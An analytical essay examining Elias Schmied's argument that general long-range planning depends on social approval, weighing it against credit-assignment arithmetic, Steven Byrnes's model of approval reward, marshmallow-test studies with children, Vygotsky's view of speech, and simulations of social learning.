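# Could a mind learn as well as humans yet never plan in general? The argument from social reward and the evidence from chimpanzees

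## What is the thought experiment, and what counts as general planning?

General planning is the ability to choose present actions for their distant effects, across many kinds of goals and in situations the planner has not met before. Adult humans do it when they save for a pension, apply for a visa or stock up on firewood. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether any other animal does, and much of the argument concerns chimpanzees. The underlying question is what a mind needs in order to plan this way. A common answer is that intelligence is enough. On this view, a sufficiently good learner's reflexes develop into rules of thumb and eventually into a general method of planning.

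Elias Schmied thinks this answer leaves out other people. In a footnote to an essay on human planning and its lessons for AI, he imagines an animal that is "just as smart as humans" and has learning algorithms no worse than theirs, but is born with less social reward. By this he means the hardcoded pleasure that humans take in other people's attention, liking and approval. He guesses that such animals would get very good at moving through their immediate surroundings and meeting their inborn needs, but would "never ever" develop what people call general planning or agency. He also mentions a "famous paper", which he does not name, that he reads as arguing that chimpanzees are this animal, and he adds that he is sceptical.

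He wrote the essay in January 2023 and published it only in 2026, warning that the writing falls short of his present standard. He calls it a braindump, says that to get the point across he hedged less than he naturally would, and admits that he barely knows anything about the relevant fields. The animal is therefore based on an intuition, with no experiment to support it. The intuition is still useful because it separates strong learning from a strong appetite for approval, which usually occur together in humans.

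The imagined animal *never* plans, though its social reward differs from a human's only in degree. There would have to be a threshold of social reward below which an animal never plans, and Schmied gives none. It is therefore unclear on which side of that threshold a real species that enjoys some company, like the chimpanzee, would fall.

### Two readings of "just as smart"

The phrase can mean that the animal learns as well as a human does, so that it would learn as much from the same experience. It can also mean that the animal achieves as much as humans do. Humans store harvests, build bridges and run ten-year research projects. If the animal did the same, it would make no sense to ask whether it would ever learn to plan, because it would already be planning.

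The question is open only if the mind equals humans in learning ability, which is evidently what Schmied means. He mentions learning algorithms specifically, and in another note he treats intelligence as the ability to learn to do tasks competently. He says there that his subject is how one gets from intelligence to long-term planning.

Learning ability is much harder to observe than achievement, though. An adult's score on a reasoning test reflects many years of schooling as well as the ability to learn. If people learn planning from one another, they presumably learn much of what looks like raw intelligence that way too. An untaught animal might then score far below an adult human while learning just as well, so a poor score does not settle whether the animal meets the premise.

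### Reward, and the social kind

Reward here means an internal signal that makes the behaviour or thought before it more likely to recur. A child who finds sugar in a jar, for example, goes back to the jar. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain produces motives, divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts from a random state and learns within a lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem" is in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genes specify how it works. Byrnes places the innate drives, and so the hardcoded rewards, in the Steering Subsystem. These drives make eating when hungry good and pain bad, and they include some of the drives behind friendship, compassion and spite. In his terms, Schmied's animal has a human Learning Subsystem and an altered Steering Subsystem.

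Social reward is reward that comes from interacting with others, such as the pleasure of a compliment. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experimental studies that used the term and found no consensus on what makes a reward social. Experiments on humans rely heavily on visual stimuli, such as smiling or attractive faces, while rodent researchers study play, grooming and huddling. A rat that likes to huddle experiences social reward in some sense, but it may not care about approval. Schmied's argument needs approval in particular, because a group can approve of almost any behaviour, including behaviour whose benefits come only much later.

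Researchers also dispute whether social rewards are inborn. Some researchers whom Stijovic and colleagues cite hold that humans have a biological predisposition to prefer happy faces and touch. Others hold that infants come to value people early in life because people meet their need for food and shelter. If the second account were true of approval, an animal with human learning ability, brought up by adults who fed it, would acquire the reward it is supposed to lack. The thought experiment therefore makes sense only if a good part of the human taste for approval is hardcoded.

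### Ordering a cake for next week

Schmied borrows an example of a plan from Byrnes, who wants a slice of a particular cake and phones a bakery a week ahead to order one. The example is good because the same phone call could have quite different causes.

Suppose a man phones the bakery whenever he passes its sign, because phoning has got him cake before. This is a habit, and it can come from associative learning, in which stimuli and actions gain value from what has followed them, without the learner imagining the future. A dog that salivates at a bell it has often heard before dinner has learned in the same way. An observer can detect a habit when circumstances change. If the bakery has shut for August, or the man no longer likes cake, he will probably still phone for a while.

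Instinct can prepare an animal for events much further ahead, so a long delay between an act and its benefit doesn't prove planning. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) gives the example of a hibernator that hoards food for the winter even though it has never lived through one. The benefit comes months later, but the animal needs no idea of winter or hunger, because the behaviour evolved by natural selection. In the cake example, the equivalent would be a person born with an urge to ring bakeries in late October. Hoarding works only while the seasons keep their pattern, and it serves no other goal.

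Suppose a hungry woman remembers that there is cake in the fridge. She walks to the kitchen, moves the milk, finds a knife and cuts a slice. This is step-by-step action. She has to take several steps in the right order, and she uses a world model, a learned internal picture of how things work, to predict what an action would lead to. Before she touches the milk, for example, she knows that moving it will uncover the cake. But she is already hungry, the reward is a minute away, and she can see at once whether each step has worked. Schmied's animal can do all of this, and he expects it to excel at such tasks.

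General planning is more demanding. Suppose a woman who has just eaten a large lunch remembers that her brother's birthday is on Saturday of next week, and calls the bakery to order a cake. The bakery is closed on Saturdays, so she arranges to collect the cake on Friday and makes a note to clear a shelf in the fridge. Hunger didn't prompt the call, she has never ordered a cake before, and she changes her plan when she learns new facts. But this example alone doesn't show that her planning is general, because she might have a specialised skill that works only for cakes. To plan in general, she must also be able to do something comparable about a leaking roof or a winter abroad, including in cases she hasn't been trained for.

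Schmied, by contrast, would say that during her telephone call the brain vividly models only the eating of the cake. The rest, on his account, is a socially learned pattern of ordering food in advance and a sentence she has absorbed from others, roughly that if you order food, food will come. When a reader asked him about the human ability to try out hypothetical scenarios, he answered that people consult a social model made of stories, not a model of the physical world.

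General planning should therefore be defined by whether a prediction of the distant outcome makes a difference to what the planner does, whatever form the prediction takes and whoever taught it. Defining it as running a built-in search procedure in the head would be a mistake. If Schmied is right, humans have no such procedure, so by that definition they would fail to plan just as his animal does, and the contrast he wants to draw would disappear. His view is compatible with the broader definition, since he grants that a person can imagine a dream job, feel drawn to it and work backwards to the steps that lead there, and that some version of general planning gets built out of social parts.

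### Foresight and future needs

Researchers who study animals have mostly tested for episodic foresight, which is narrower than general planning. It means imagining a particular future event and acting on it, as when a host pictures the guests at dinner, remembers that one of them cannot eat nuts, and changes the food order. Suddendorf and Corballis group it with memory of particular events in one's own past, and call the two together mental time travel. They cite several signs that the two are linked. For example, amnesic patients who cannot answer simple questions about yesterday also cannot say what might happen tomorrow, and children begin to answer both kinds of question accurately at about age four.

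An ape cannot report what it imagines, so Suddendorf and Corballis propose a standard based on behaviour. The animal must act voluntarily to solve a future problem that is not yet pressing. The experimenter must rule out chance, inborn predisposition, learned responses to present cues, and general knowledge as explanations. Suddendorf and Corballis think the most convincing tests would require the animal to transfer its solution to new situations and across different domains.

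That is close to, but not the same as, a test of general planning. A shopkeeper can order Christmas stock in September because he knows that December is busy, without picturing it. An animal might similarly fail every test of episodic foresight and still plan from general knowledge. An animal could also pass one such test but have foresight only about food.

The requirement that the problem not yet press on the animal matches an older idea, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which says that animals other than humans cannot act for a need they do not feel now. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* illustrates it by contrasting a shopper who buys a week's groceries when she is not hungry with a hungry animal that works out a path through a maze to food, though it also notes that studies of several primates now challenge the hypothesis. Thom and Clayton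 (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, observe that research on animal planning has often treated disproof of the hypothesis as the gold standard. The reasoning is that anyone who experiences a future scene in advance should feel some of the motives that belong to it, and those motives can then compete with the present ones. Byrnes gives the human example of a buyer who feels sick when he rings the bakery and finds the thought of cake disgusting, but orders it anyway because he will want it next week.

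However, the hypothesis is an imperfect test of general planning, because it concerns which need an animal can act for rather than the planning horizon, the time between an action and the outcome it is chosen for. A hungry hunter who sets out on a ten-day journey after game is surely planning, even though he feels the need from the first hour. The hibernator is probably not planning, even though it stores food it does not need yet. Experiments on future needs are therefore relevant to Schmied's animal, but passing or failing one does not directly show whether an animal can plan in general.

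### Three claims in one footnote

Schmied's guess, together with his remark about chimpanzees, contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

One claim is that humans learn long-range planning socially. Schmied gives the example of a teenager near the end of high school who starts looking at colleges. The average teenager, he says, does this because it is the normal thing to do, or because it fits the kind of person he or she wants to be. He concedes that some people reason backwards from their goals. "Socially" here covers both copying others and seeking their approval, and a creature can do the first without the second. It might copy its neighbour's trick purely because the trick brings food, without caring what the neighbour thinks. Evidence that children learn planning from adults would therefore support the claim about humans without showing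 whether approval drives the learning.

The claim about minds in general is much stronger. It is that general planning could not arise without social reward. Schmied's argument for it relies on credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later outcome, which gets harder as the delay grows. How humans learn cannot establish that social reward is necessary. Nearly everyone learns long division from a teacher, for example, but somebody first worked it out without one. A single mind that planned generally with little or no social reward would refute the claim.

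Schmied himself doubts the claim that chimpanzees are a real example of the imagined animal. The claim is true only if chimpanzees learn about as well as humans, have weaker inborn social reward, and do not plan in general. Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence of mental time travel in any nonhuman animal, but their review is evidence only about planning. If chimpanzees are worse learners than humans, that could explain a failure to plan without any appeal to reward. If they do plan, they are not Schmied's animal, but they refute his claim about minds in general only if their social reward is weak.

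## Why might long-range planning depend on social reward?

Schmied guesses that his animal would never plan, because credit assignment is difficult. He suspects that the brain fails to connect a reward with the action that earned it when the two are a week apart. In his view, humans overcome this problem because other people reward them long before the outcome arrives.

### A week in one-second steps

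Computer scientists who build programs that learn from reward usually describe the effect of delay with a discount factor, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay, so a reward n steps away has a weight of γⁿ. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of its full value.

Suppose a woman phones the bakery a week before she eats the cake, and her brain makes one decision a second. The week then contains 7 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 604,800 steps. A discount factor of 0.999 takes only a thousandth off the reward's value at each step, but over the whole week it leaves 0.999 to the power of 604,800, or about 10⁻²⁶³, which is effectively zero. For the cake to retain half its value, the factor would have to be about 0.99999885.

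| Delay | Steps at one a second | Weight left if γ = 0.999 | γ needed to keep half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 94% | 0.9885 |
| 15 minutes | 900 | 41% | 0.99923 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 2.7% | 0.99981 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.999992 |
| 1 week | 604,800 | about 10⁻²⁶³ | 0.99999885 |

A learner with a factor of 0.999 would do well at fetching cake from the fridge and would learn nothing from ordering it.

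A higher factor restores the weight of the phone call, along with that of everything else she did. At 0.99999885, the credit for one second differs from the credit for the next by about one part in a million. If the woman sneezed just after she hung up, the sneeze gets practically the same credit for the cake as the call does. The second difficulty, then, is that the learner has to know *which* of its actions to credit. A three-minute call is 180 of the 604,800 steps, and during the others she ate some twenty meals, each a reward that gave credit to the steps before it. Repetition would eventually separate the calls from the sneezes, because only the calls regularly precede cake. But few people order enough cakes for that, and general planning includes plans the planner has never tried.

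The simplest learning algorithms also need many repetitions to link a reward to actions taken long before it. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the learner stores a value for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the value of the action it just took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best value available in the next situation. In the plainest version, the first cake raises only the value of the last step before eating, the second cake raises the value of the step before that, and so on. At one cake a week, it would take 604,800 weeks, or about 11,600 years, for the value of the phone call to rise. Programmers can speed this up greatly, for example by letting the learner replay remembered steps between real ones.

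These figures depend on the length of a step. If the woman's brain treated each day as one decision, the week would have seven steps, and even a factor of 0.999 would leave more than 99% of the weight. Brains presumably group their actions into larger units. But the learner must first have found the useful units, and must know that "ordered a cake on Tuesday" is worth remembering while "wore the blue jumper on Tuesday" isn't. So larger steps solve the first difficulty but leave most of the second.

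One commenter on the essay objected that he could surely get better at solitaire if someone locked him in a room with a pack of cards and the rules. He then wondered whether such learning is limited to problems with quick feedback. Schmied replied that this limit was his core argument, and that anything else is "intractable to learn".

"Intractable" is too strong, because the arithmetic only rules out passing credit back through a week of raw experience. A learner could instead work out from general knowledge that ordering leads to cake, and Byrnes thinks that people do this with a learned world model. Schmied asks in response how they learned the general knowledge. That's a fair question, but it doesn't prove that only other people could have supplied that knowledge.

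### How approval could fill the gap

Suppose the woman's husband overhears the call and says how thoughtful she is. His praise deals with both difficulties. It comes within seconds, well before the cake, so even an impatient learner gives it almost full weight. It also identifies the action being rewarded, because he praises her for ordering the cake and not for anything else she did around that time.

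Approval, unlike sugar, can also attach to almost any behaviour. An animal rewarded by others' approval can therefore learn an extremely wide range of behaviours, and some process can then select among them. Schmied thinks this is why agency arose in deeply social animals.

Social reward can support long-range planning only if groups admire habits that serve people's goals, and a group can just as easily admire people who squander their harvest. Schmied suggests that cultural evolution solved this problem. Over thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of years, people whose habits happened to serve their goals did better than others and gained status, so others copied them. Nobody had to understand why the habits worked. In effect, the group does the credit assignment over generations, and each child receives the result as a set of things that people admire.

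His example of a teenager who starts looking at colleges fits this well. No eighteen-year-old has learned from experience that a degree is worthwhile, since nobody can live the years from eighteen to thirty twice and compare. But parents and teachers are pleased at every stage of applying to college. His more advanced example is the founder of a start-up. In Silicon Valley, he says, successful founders get a lot of status, and the role requires people to describe themselves as pursuing a goal. Newcomers also pick up smaller habits that come with the role, such as working hard, asking for help and pushing people. A newcomer who wants to be that sort of person ends up doing much of what a planner would do.

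This doesn't yet explain why planning would be general, since admired routines for colleges and companies don't help with a leaking roof. Schmied's exchange with a reader called Julian suggests how Schmied would explain it. Julian described getting a visa to live in the United Kingdom. He had compared the visa routes, worked out when he needed to graduate, estimated his odds from earlier applicants' reports, and written the application for officials who he believed mark against a fixed rubric. Schmied answered that Julian must at some point have absorbed these patterns out of a wish to be diligent, or impressively clever, or someone who knows how to get his way. A wish like that isn't tied to visas, and if people admire "thinking ahead" in itself, they would also admire it in someone planning a roof repair.

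This is ingenious, but Schmied is guessing at the history of another man's mind, as he acknowledges, and he could tell the same story about any competent person. His more testable argument is that strong desires with no social side don't seem to produce long-range plans. He says that most drug addicts do not plan long-term to get drugs. If people had a general planning method that served any goal, we would expect them to use it to satisfy their strongest cravings. But he gives no data, and addiction is a poor test case because it may itself reduce how far ahead people plan. Smokers who buy several cartons before a long trip abroad also seem to be planning for a craving they don't yet feel.

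Copying successful people also has a credit problem. An admirer of a rich founder can't see which habits produced the wealth, and may copy irrelevant ones, such as the founder's diet. Selection over many people and generations could weed out the useless habits if the environment stayed stable for long enough. This would be slower for long-range planning, because the benefits of a ten-year plan take ten years to show.

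### The medical student and the saver

Steven Byrnes also makes approval central to human plans, but in a different role. Byrnes (2025), *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, describes a signal he calls approval reward. It fires most strongly when a person is with someone else and each is paying attention to the other. If the other person seems pleased, that feels good. The signal then generalises to times when the other person is absent and one only imagines what they would think. He thinks it probably fires thousands of times a day for most people.

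One of Byrnes's examples is an 18-year-old who decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. At one decision a second, 15 years is about 473 million steps, but Byrnes considers the discount factor irrelevant, however close to 1 it is. The student has never been a doctor, so there is no past reward for any learning rule to pass back. Something must motivate the student *now*, and Byrnes claims it is almost always an immediate approval reward.

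His other example is someone who saves for three months to buy a car. Byrnes thinks the saver already feels good, because the pride outweighs the discomfort, whereas most people would describe this as doing something unpleasant now for a benefit later. The saver is probably telling friends about the plan from time to time, or at least imagining doing so.

As evidence, Byrnes says that people become suspicious when they can't find an immediate social motive for what someone does. Some people take a higher-paid job in order to give the money to charity, a practice known as earning to give. According to Byrnes, most listeners assume that this is a lie and that the person really wants the salary and status. He adds that the practice has become more common, probably because a community now admires it. The observation is plausible, but it shows only what people believe about one another's motives.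 They might also be suspicious because most people who take well-paid jobs do want the money.

Byrnes thinks approval motivates a person to carry out a plan, but the steps come from the person's knowledge of the world, such as the student's knowledge that doctors need chemistry. Schmied uses approval to explain how people acquired the steps in the first place. Byrnes could be right about the student's pride even if Schmied is wrong about where plans come from.

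Byrnes's version is also hard to test by removing the audience, because imagined audiences trigger approval reward too. If a saver tells nobody, Byrnes can say that the saver is imagining telling someone. Experimenters can still test whether a stronger social motive makes people act more for a delayed reward, as psychologists have done with small children.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the marshmallow test, an adult offers a child one treat now, or two if the child can wait until the adult comes back. Psychologists long used it to measure self-control. In recent versions, they have varied who will find out whether the child waited, what other children did, or who else the outcome affects.

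Reputation has a large effect on how long young children wait for a reward. *Delay of Gratification as Reputation Management* (Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of 273 three- and four-year-olds in China, in which researchers told some of the children that their teacher or a peer would find out how long they had waited. According to The Psychologist's *A new take on the marshmallow test* (2020), fewer than 25% waited the full 15 minutes in the ordinary test, compared with 40% when a peer would find out and almost 70% when the teacher would. The experimenter never said that waiting was good. Gail Heyman, one of the researchers, told Kiderra, who reported on the work for the University of California, that children constantly look for cues about what people around them value.

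In 2023 Ma, Heyman and colleagues asked how much of children's ordinary waiting is for the adult's benefit. They gave 210 preschool children in China a sticker or a cookie, and told them that a box on a timer would release more after 15 minutes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests* reports that 10% waited for one extra sticker when they believed they could leave without the researcher knowing, and 40% when they had to ring a bell to tell her they were leaving. With cookies the figures were 10% and 43%. Without the bell, offering three extra rather than one raised the share who waited from 10% to 13% for cookies and from 10% to 33% for stickers. Much of children's apparent patience for a treat may therefore be a wish not to look impatient in front of an adult. Fear of getting into trouble could produce the same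 results, and the bell doesn't separate that from a wish for approval.

Children also respond to what their own group does. Doebel and Munakata (2018), in *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, put American three- and four-year-olds in a green shirt and told them that they belonged to the green group. Some then heard that the green children had waited for two marshmallows and the orange children hadn't. Others heard the reverse, and a control group heard nothing about waiting. The median child waited the full 15 minutes allowed if the green group had waited, 9.48 minutes if it hadn't, and 2.95 minutes in the control group. These data are noisy. The main comparison, between the first two groups, just missed statistical significance (p = .07), and the gap between 9.48 and 2.95 minutes was not significant either.

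The second experiment, with 87 children and wording that avoided hinting which group the experimenter preferred, gave a clearer result. The median waiting times were 14.95 and 5.77 minutes (p = .015). Nearly all of the effect came from the 63 children who favoured their own group when asked, for instance, who should get a sticker. Doebel and Munakata then described pairs of unfamiliar children, one who waited and one who didn't, and asked which one the child liked more. Children whose group had waited preferred the patient one 74% of the time, against 53% for the others. The stories involved cookies, stickers and money as well as marshmallows, so the children had picked up a liking for patience that extended beyond the treat in front of them. Schmied's account requires this kind of general admiration, although here the children only expressed it about other people.

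The group effect found in American children also appears in Japanese children. Munakata, Yanaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Group Influences on Children’s Delay of Gratification*, offered 106 Japanese preschoolers a series of choices between one sticker now and three at the end of the session. The children chose to wait on 59% of trials if they believed their group had waited, and on 43% if they believed it hadn't. The researchers also measured how much the children trusted members of their group and how well they remembered information about them, but neither explained the effect.

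A child might also wait for a partner's sake. Koomen, Grueneisen and Herrmann (2020), in *Children Delay Gratification for Cooperative Ends*, tested 207 five- and six-year-olds in Germany and Kenya. Two children who had just played together sat in separate rooms for ten minutes, each with a cookie. In one condition, each child could earn a second cookie by waiting, whatever the partner did. In another, neither got a second cookie unless both waited. A child who considered only the chance of getting a second cookie should wait less often in the second condition, because the partner might give in. But 48.6% waited when they depended on each other, against 26.5% when they didn't. In a third condition, children believed that their partner's second cookie depended on them but that their own did not depend on their partner. There, 42.0% waited, which was not significantly different from either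 of the other conditions.

In all three conditions, about a quarter of the children ate the cookie within the first minute. Among those who got past that point, 64% of the mutually dependent children held out to the end, compared with 37% of the children on their own. Having a partner seems to have made children much more likely to keep waiting, but hardly any more likely to start. Koomen and colleagues suggest that the children felt an obligation, and the children did know they would see their partner again afterwards. But they may equally have wanted their partner to have a cookie, out of concern for the other child rather than a desire for approval.

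A later experiment is even harder to interpret as an effect of approval. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025) showed 66 British children a recording of a partner who either promised not to eat his treat or said he thought he would eat it. The children waited 403 seconds on average after the promise and 229 seconds after the other statement. A promise may create an obligation, but it also makes the second treat more likely, which is itself a good reason to wait longer.

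These experiments are good evidence that social motives help children wait, but they provide no evidence that approval creates planning, because no child had to plan. The adult explained what the reward was, when it would come and how to get it, and the child only had to wait. In every experiment, some children waited even without the added social motive.

A discount factor shows how much the marshmallow test differs from the bakery case. Suppose a child has a discount factor of 0.999 per second. Two marshmallows in 15 minutes are then worth 0.81 of a marshmallow now, slightly less than the one on the plate, so a small amount of expected praise would be enough to persuade the child to wait. The cake a week away is worth practically nothing to the same child, so approval would have to provide the entire motive for ordering it. Results from the marshmallow test can't show whether approval could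 do that, or whether only approval could.

### Planning in words

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed a different way that other people might make children into planners. He was arguing partly against Wolfgang Köhler, who had studied how chimpanzees use tools and had occasionally compared children's responses with theirs. Vygotsky and Luria (1930) thought this comparison had misled everyone who followed Köhler, because it treated children's practical intelligence as a continuation of animal psychology.

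According to the teaching slide *Vygotsky compares a 4-5 year old child to W. Köhler’s apes*, an ape can use a tool to get food if it sees the two together. A child can also use words to connect a tool and a target, set future goals and get a sense of time. A child who says "I need the stool from the kitchen" is considering how to use the stool while it is still in another room. Words could similarly let the child plan for a future event, such as a shop opening on Friday.

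Children first learn this speech by talking with others. *Situational Binding and Inner Speech* describes the theory that children begin speaking to themselves at about three. At first this private speech mostly accompanies what they are doing, but later it turns into silent thought and becomes central to planning and directing their actions. Doebel and Munakata happened to record similar speech in their first experiment. 73% of the children talked to themselves while they waited, and 40% of those whose group had waited mentioned the green group, compared with fewer than 20% in the other conditions. The experiment can't show whether the talk helped them wait.

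Vygotsky's proposal fits well with Schmied's idea that a plan is partly a sentence absorbed from others. It also addresses the worry about generality better than a stock of admired routines does, since a child who has learned to talk through one problem can talk through another. But the proposal explains planning through language, and approval need not be involved. An animal that learned to speak because speech got it food and answers might plan in words without caring what anyone thought of it.

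### Copying without applause

Schmied's animal has no desire for approval, but nobody has said that it can't copy others. Another commenter on the essay also distinguished learning through other people from learning to win their approval. The commenter thought the essay was about learning through other people, but allowed that approval and disapproval affect which rules of thumb a person keeps.

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) uses computer simulations to show how much copying can do on its own. Simulated learners were put in a maze of 100 squares with prizes of different sizes at fixed points. Each learner had 20 attempts of at most 40 moves. During the first ten attempts, some could watch an expert that already knew the maze. The expert never reacted to them, so they received no approval, and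 they did not try to work out what it wanted or believed.

The researchers compared two simple ways of using the expert. Some learners tended to move towards it. Others added a bonus to the value of any action they saw it take. The researchers also compared learners that used only Q-learning with learners that also built a world model of the maze and practised on imagined moves.

While the expert was present, every kind of social learner did better than the best solitary one. After it left, performance collapsed among learners that had followed the expert without a world model, and they did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. Those with a world model kept improving and ended up ahead of all the others. Their picture of the maze was also closer to the expert's than a solitary learner's was. When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the prizes, the learners with world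 models adapted.

So a learner can acquire a better basis for planning from others without any approval, at least in a small maze. The bonus for copied actions does resemble an inborn social reward, and someone defending Schmied could say that his animal should lack that too. But the followers had no such bonus, only a tendency to stay close, which many animals that live in groups have.

However, the maze leaves out the difficulty that the argument began with. Each attempt lasted at most 40 moves, and a prize 40 moves away keeps 67% of its weight under the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used to calculate the ideal values. Solitary learners with a world model also did reasonably well.

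Over longer periods, copying would teach a person what to do, and approval would keep him doing it. Suppose a young farmer copies a prosperous neighbour and plants an orchard. He learns from the neighbour how to dig, space the trees and prune them. But the trees bear no fruit for five years, and in the meantime ordinary learning from reward would teach him to stop, because the digging takes effort every day and brings in nothing. He needs some other reason to keep digging, and the village's admiration or his own pride in the saplings could reward him from the first afternoon.

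## Could a mind learn to plan far ahead without social reward?

Approval could keep the young farmer digging for the five years until his trees bear fruit. Schmied claims that, for minds in general, nothing except social reward would sustain such effort across every kind of goal. One obvious alternative is the thought of the fruit. If imagining the harvest felt good today, and felt better as his plans for it became more definite, the farmer would have a reason to dig that didn't depend on his neighbours' approval.

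### From the first bite to the phone call

Byrnes has sketched how this could work in a brain, using the example of the cake order. The cake is a prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake that he imagines having first eaten two years earlier.

Throughout life, the cortex predicts what the senses will report next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Byrnes thinks it builds its world model mostly in this way. The corrections come from the senses, so this kind of learning doesn't depend on reward, although reward influences what a person goes and looks at. By the time he sits down to the cake in the sketch, he already has a vast web of concepts, such as grass, standing up and slices of cake.

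Then he takes a bite. If asked beforehand, he would have said the cake would be very good, but in a bodily sense he expected only mild pleasure. The taste signal goes both to the cortex and to the brainstem, where inborn circuits respond with saliva, hormones and a change in heart rate. Byrnes supposes that the brain contains perhaps hundreds of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes in whatever the person is thinking and predicts how the brainstem will respond. Here their predictions were too low, so the brainstem sent them a correction and they adjusted. The predictor that matters most for planning estimates valence, roughly how good or bad a thought seems. From then on, the idea of eating this cake has a higher valence.

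This is the only step where credit for the taste has to reach backwards, and it reaches back just a couple of seconds. The credit gives value to a *thought*, which he can have anywhere, including at his desk two years later. The 604,800 steps between the phone call and the cake no longer matter, because no learning rule has to carry credit across them.

Byrnes explains how a pleasant thought leads to a plan by ranking thoughts by how "real" they are. An idle thought about the cake is the least real, followed by a possible way of getting some, a decision to do it, and finally a forkful on its way to the mouth. Byrnes thinks the predictors learn very early in life that the most real thoughts often come just before the thing itself, and that vaguer thoughts often come just before more definite ones. So once the cake has value, all of these thoughts acquire some, and the more real ones acquire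 more. The brain tends to keep thoughts that raise valence and drop thoughts that lower it. Moving from "cake would be nice" to "I could ring the bakery" therefore feels like an immediate improvement, while going back to the idle thought feels like a loss.

One commenter objected that the mind should then favor fantasy over planning. Vividly imagining a mouthful of cake activates the idea of eating it much more strongly than thinking about finding a cash machine to buy eggs and milk to bake one, even though only the errand produces cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell a workable plan from a daydream, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, and the predictors would learn to use it. He has since rewritten this part of his account to avoid saying what makes a thought "real", and he admits that he has no rigorous model of this step.

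The ladder explains why a good plan would feel good once someone had thought of it, but it explains much less about how anyone thinks of it, which is a large gap. AI researchers have run into the same problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) splits planning into a world model, which predicts the results of hypothetical actions, and a planner, which generates, evaluates and improves sequences of actions. The paper notes that activity in the hippocampus can represent a route before the action starts, which supports the view that brains simulate ahead. But it describes learning a planner on top of a finished world model as an open problem. Earlier systems relied on rules that programmers wrote, copied a conventional method, or optimised only the next action.

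Prediction alone isn't enough to plan far ahead. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. Even someone with a perfect world model, who could predict where any sequence leads, couldn't check them all. The man who wants cake avoids this search because he already knows how to order one.

### How does anyone learn that ordering works?

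Schmied asks how the man came to believe "order food and it will come". If his brain predicts on Tuesday that a cake will arrive, it finds out a week later whether it was right, so learning from prediction involves the same delay as learning from reward. If he deduced the rule from more general knowledge, he must have learned that knowledge too. Schmied concludes that the brain never solves this problem.

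The objection is strong against a learner that has to keep a prediction active for a week and then adjust whatever it was doing when it made the prediction. Memory makes the task easier. When a box arrives with the bakery's name on it, the man can recall the phone call, so he thinks of the call and the cake within seconds of each other. He has to recall the call and not the sneeze that followed it, but the name on the box helps.

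A learner can also learn about many slow processes a short piece at a time. An animal that passes the same fig tree every morning and remembers yesterday's figs can notice that today's are a little softer and darker. After enough mornings, it could come to expect green figs to become edible in a few weeks, without being told. Ordering a cake by phone is harder to learn this way because the customer sees nothing happen between the call and the cake's arrival. But a customer at a bakery counter asks for bread and gets it in under a minute. Someone who has learned this could extend it to ordering a meal that takes half an hour, then a coat that takes a few days.

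So general knowledge about distant outcomes doesn't have to come from week-long predictions. It may still come largely from other people, as knowledge about bakeries surely does. But that does little to support Schmied's argument, because an animal can learn facts from others without wanting their approval.

Schmied gave a better reply to Julian, the reader with the visa. Julian knows that he needs a visa to live in the United Kingdom. Schmied says that this was at first just words Julian had heard, and that his brain kept them for a social reason. Schmied has often heard the name of the Congo's capital but can't recall it, because knowing it was never part of being the sort of person he wanted to be. On this view, social reward acts before planning begins, because it determines which facts a person remembers and therefore which plans they can make.

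This is plausible for visas and capitals but not for cake. An animal that loved cake would have a good reason to remember where cakes come from, but no such reason to remember how roofs leak or when rivers flood until a leak or flood affected it. General planning requires a stock of knowledge that served no need when the planner acquired it, so Schmied's animal would need some other motive for collecting it.

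### Curiosity and control

Curiosity is a natural candidate to replace social reward. It rewards a learner at the moment of discovery, even if the knowledge takes a long time to become useful.

In a discussion with Byrnes, one commenter argued that curiosity and a drive for control are the simplest and most basic human drives, and that a mind could hardly learn as well as humans without them. The real world rarely gives rewards like the points in an Atari game, so a learner that relied on such rewards would learn very little. Understanding your surroundings and being able to affect them helps with nearly every long-term goal, so a learner that enjoys both for their own sake makes progress towards goals it doesn't have yet. The commenter thought this explained why children play and why people learn the value of money so quickly.

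Researchers call the drive for control "empowerment" and define it mathematically. In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment over *n* steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations it could bring about in that many steps. Suppose a caged monkey could bring about 8 different situations in the next ten seconds. Its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If picking up a key raises the number to 64, its empowerment rises to 6 bits. A monkey with this drive would enjoy picking up the key even before it had opened anything or wanted anything outside the cage.

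But the monkey can feel this pleasure only if it can predict what the key will let it do within ten seconds. To get the same pleasure from signing a pension form, it would have to predict what it could do in thirty years. A drive for control can therefore reward only effects that the mind's world model can predict. It can still sometimes produce far-sighted *behaviour*. A person with savings can do more this afternoon than a person without them, so even a short-sighted love of control would reward saving. Someone who saved for this reason would be well off in old age without having planned for it, just as the hibernator stores food for winter without planning.

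Byrnes doubts that curiosity alone would lead a mind anywhere useful. A curious learner could study clouds or pebbles indefinitely, or run a simple mathematical rule in its head that generates endlessly complex patterns. He suggests that the simplest set of drives for a powerful artificial mind would combine curiosity with an inborn interest in people and their language. That interest is social, but Schmied's argument depends on a different social drive, wanting to be liked. An animal could find people fascinating and listen to everything they said without caring whether they liked it.

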